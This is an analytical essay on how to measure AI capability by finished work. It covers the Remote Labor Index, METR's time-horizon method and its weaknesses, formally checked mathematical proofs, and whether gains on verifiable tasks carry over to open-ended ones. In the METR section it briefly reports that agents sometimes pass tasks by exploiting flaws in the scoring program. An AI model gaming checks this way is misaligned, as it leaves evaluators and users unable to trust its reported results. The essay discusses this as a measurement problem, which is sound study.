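In 2005, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test. A human-level machine would have to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers could track progress by the share of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later suggested a single task, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee. The robot would have to find the coffee, a mug and the machine, and work out how to use them.

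Neither test requires a machine to seem human. But a robot that passed the coffee test might not be able to do anything else, and a program without a body would fail it no matter how capable it was. Nilsson's test covers far more, though nobody could test a machine on every job.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a practical version of the employment test for work done on a computer. They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the website Upwork for samples of their past work. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and audio production. Each comes with a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

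An AI agent receives the brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority of evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

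In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one requested, and about 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files. A corrupted file is a fair reason for a low score here because a client cannot use it, though it would be an auxiliary factor in a test of reasoning.

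Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Astra had scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning, so a system can learn unfamiliar games very efficiently and still fail most freelance jobs.

The 41.3% is measured against the professionals, who score 100% by definition because their own work is the standard. It therefore does not mean "less than half as capable as a person". Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer, given the same brief, would match the first. The projects also come from many specialists, and few people could produce an animation, a floor plan and a sound mix that clients would pay for. Claude Fable 5.2 can probably complete more of the index than almost any individual.

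The evaluators' reliability is also less certain than it looks. They agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but nearly all the work was bad, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. Two projects in five now succeed, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

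### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures finished work by how long it would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent succeeds at in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very long times.) It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The curve can be written as

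P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 1/2.

For the best public models of early 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon. The two figures imply a k of 2/3, which gives these success rates:

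| Time a person needs | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 28% |

The estimate was rough, with a range of 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are fairly consistent, since a horizon of 12 hours would reach 40 hours in a little over six months at that rate.

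A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are also new to each project, so an employee who knew the code could often finish sooner.

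### When human time is a poor guide

The time horizon can be used for machines that do not work like people, but only on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for the machine. A calculator is a counterexample, as it was for the demand scales. Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks at every length because what makes a task hard for it is unrelated to how long people take. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so it has no time horizon.

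Language models fit the assumption better than that, but unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones, a tenfold jump in its horizon. The next tenfold jump, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger gain.

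Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in difficulty. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could hardly predict the outcome of such a task from its length alone.

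The human times are themselves uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

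Progress on long tasks is also hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, partly because the newest models failed so few of its tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on weeks of work is expensive, so testers increasingly have to estimate how long people would take.

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. So even when a test measures results, someone may need to check how the agent got them.

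### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to a measure that depends only on results. A proof checker is a program that confirms, line by line, that a proof follows from accepted axioms by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to a proof by a professor, a language model or a theorem prover. Fluent writing does not affect the result, and the proof does not have to resemble anything a person would write.

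In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI has also announced results on open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

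Testing models on a problem with no known proof avoids several problems with human tests. The models could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one. If they take a clever shortcut, the proof is shorter but still valid. The scale also extends beyond human level, since a system can prove things that no person has.

The measurement still requires human judgment. A checker confirms that the formal statement is proved, but a mathematician has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the conjecture. Someone also has to decide which theorems count. A program could produce a million valid proofs of facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, so the number of proofs is a poor measure of progress. Problems that mathematicians have struggled with for decades are a much better choice, though they reflect what humans find interesting and difficult.

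The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, but weak evidence about anything else. A specialised theorem prover that found the same proof would deserve the same credit in mathematics, yet it might be unable to read an email. If a general-purpose model finds the proof, the evidence that it is general has to come from its other work. One success also does not show how many other problems the model tried or how much computing it used.

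Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a program can check a proof, but no program can check a floor plan, a legal strategy or a choice of research topic in the same way.

### Whose work counts, and at what cost?

Jobs exist because people can do them and someone will pay for them, so a list of jobs leaves out work that only a machine could do, such as reading every document in a large archive in an afternoon. Briefs and file formats also suit human workers. But the Remote Labor Index also somewhat favors current AI, because it leaves out many things that people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs, tutoring and other work with clients, and project management and other work in teams, so an agent could complete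 every project and still work poorly with other people. They also excluded back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

As in any other test, the ranking can depend on how the projects are weighted. In October 2025, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, so Grok 4 ranked higher by number. GPT-5 ranked higher by the value of the projects each completed, $1,180 to $858, although both amounts were less than 1% of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth.

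The automation rate also can't show how far an agent exceeds human level, because work that barely matches the professional's counts as much as work that is far better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also compare agents' work in pairs and give each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. The human baseline is fixed at 1,000, and an agent can score higher, though Manus scored about 510.

Tools affect these results, as they affected ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. The difference is only about two projects, so it could be chance. METR chooses the software for each model after trying the software on a small set of practice tasks, and checks that the model had enough computation to finish. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but an employer with different software or a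 smaller budget may get less from the model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day. A researcher who spends that much may get several attempts at each problem. The Remote Labor Index includes a measure that accounts for cost, called autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if the client always picks the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI. An agent that charges $300 to finish a project a human would do for $200 raises the automation rate but does not affect autoflation.

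### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies can also measure the work that agents do for their own staff. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
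| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | not given | 25% |

Agents improved quickly on tasks of both lengths, but the type of task made more difference than the length. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask for. If nine tasks in ten were monitoring and one was serving code, agents would succeed about 74% of the time, but if the proportions were reversed, the same agents would succeed about 30% of the time. As researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, they may give them more of those tasks, which would raise the average without any change in ability. Or they may give better agents harder work, which would hide an improvement.

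These figures look low beside METR's horizon of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at 80% reliability. Naam extrapolated METR's results to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of early September, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work. Naam concludes that benchmarks are badly misleading because they favour clear-cut tasks.

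Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task that takes them a day may take an OpenAI researcher much less. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index. Researchers may also ask agents to do impossible things, while METR's tasks mostly have known solutions. But these differences seem unlikely to add up to a factor of 133, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

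The value of an agent that succeeds 46% of the time also depends on how easy its work is to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. If she can check the agent's result in half an hour and redoes the failures herself, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, which is slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

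### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's November update supports this view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

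Measured progress may run well ahead of progress in work generally, plausibly because the tasks most common in tests are also the easiest for developers to train on. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. Testers prefer the same tasks because they are easy to score.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at a task without improving more slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that what models learn from checkable tasks partly carries over to them. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The Remote Labor Index partly supports his view, because people rather than programs judge the work and the best score has risen from 2.5% to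 41.3%. But its freelance projects come with a brief and a definite product, so they are much less open-ended than choosing what to research.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "growing" means. Suppose the horizon for checkable work is 40 hours, open-ended work is exactly two years behind, and both horizons double every 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon for checkable work would grow from 40 hours to about 400, and the horizon for open-ended work from about 24 minutes to about 4 hours. The difference in hours would grow tenfold, but open-ended work would still be two years behind. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right that the chasm is growing even if Todd is right about the delay.

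A single round of rejected papers does not show how fast the agents were improving. To find out whether the delay is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and have experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly.

### Would the same system manage a new job?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose. Earlier automation did not show such skills. Electronic calculators, for example, replaced the people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs those people retrained for.

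The condition about overfitting is the most doubtful part of the argument. In the Remote Labor Index, 230 projects are private, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. But a developer could buy thousands of similar projects and train a model on those. The model would then get better at animation and floor plans, but not necessarily at jobs that nobody had thought to include. This is Reynolds's question of whether a result extends to tasks outside the test.

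Current results are mixed. On RoboDojo, a simulated robotics test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, while the other models in Anthropic's table scored between 27.6% and 39.4%. Controlling a robot has little in common with freelance design, so the model's lead on the Remote Labor Index does not seem to come only from practice at such projects. Its lead was much smaller on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, where it scored 66.1% against a rubric and a model that had completed only 21.3% of the freelance projects scored 61.2%. That model had a slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785. If two tests of office work can rank the same models differently, neither can predict very precisely how well a model would do an office job that is in neither test.

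Finished work also shows little about how efficiently a system learns. A system that trained for months on one kind of work gets the same credit as one that read the manual that morning, although only the second has shown the efficient learning that Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

A tester could check for this by keeping whole types of work out of the published index, as Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks to test their predictions. New occupations would be especially useful, since developers cannot have trained a system on work that did not yet exist. The tester could give the system the same introduction a new employee gets and record its success in the first and fourth weeks. If the system did about as well in new occupations as in familiar ones, its automation rate would be much better evidence of general ability.
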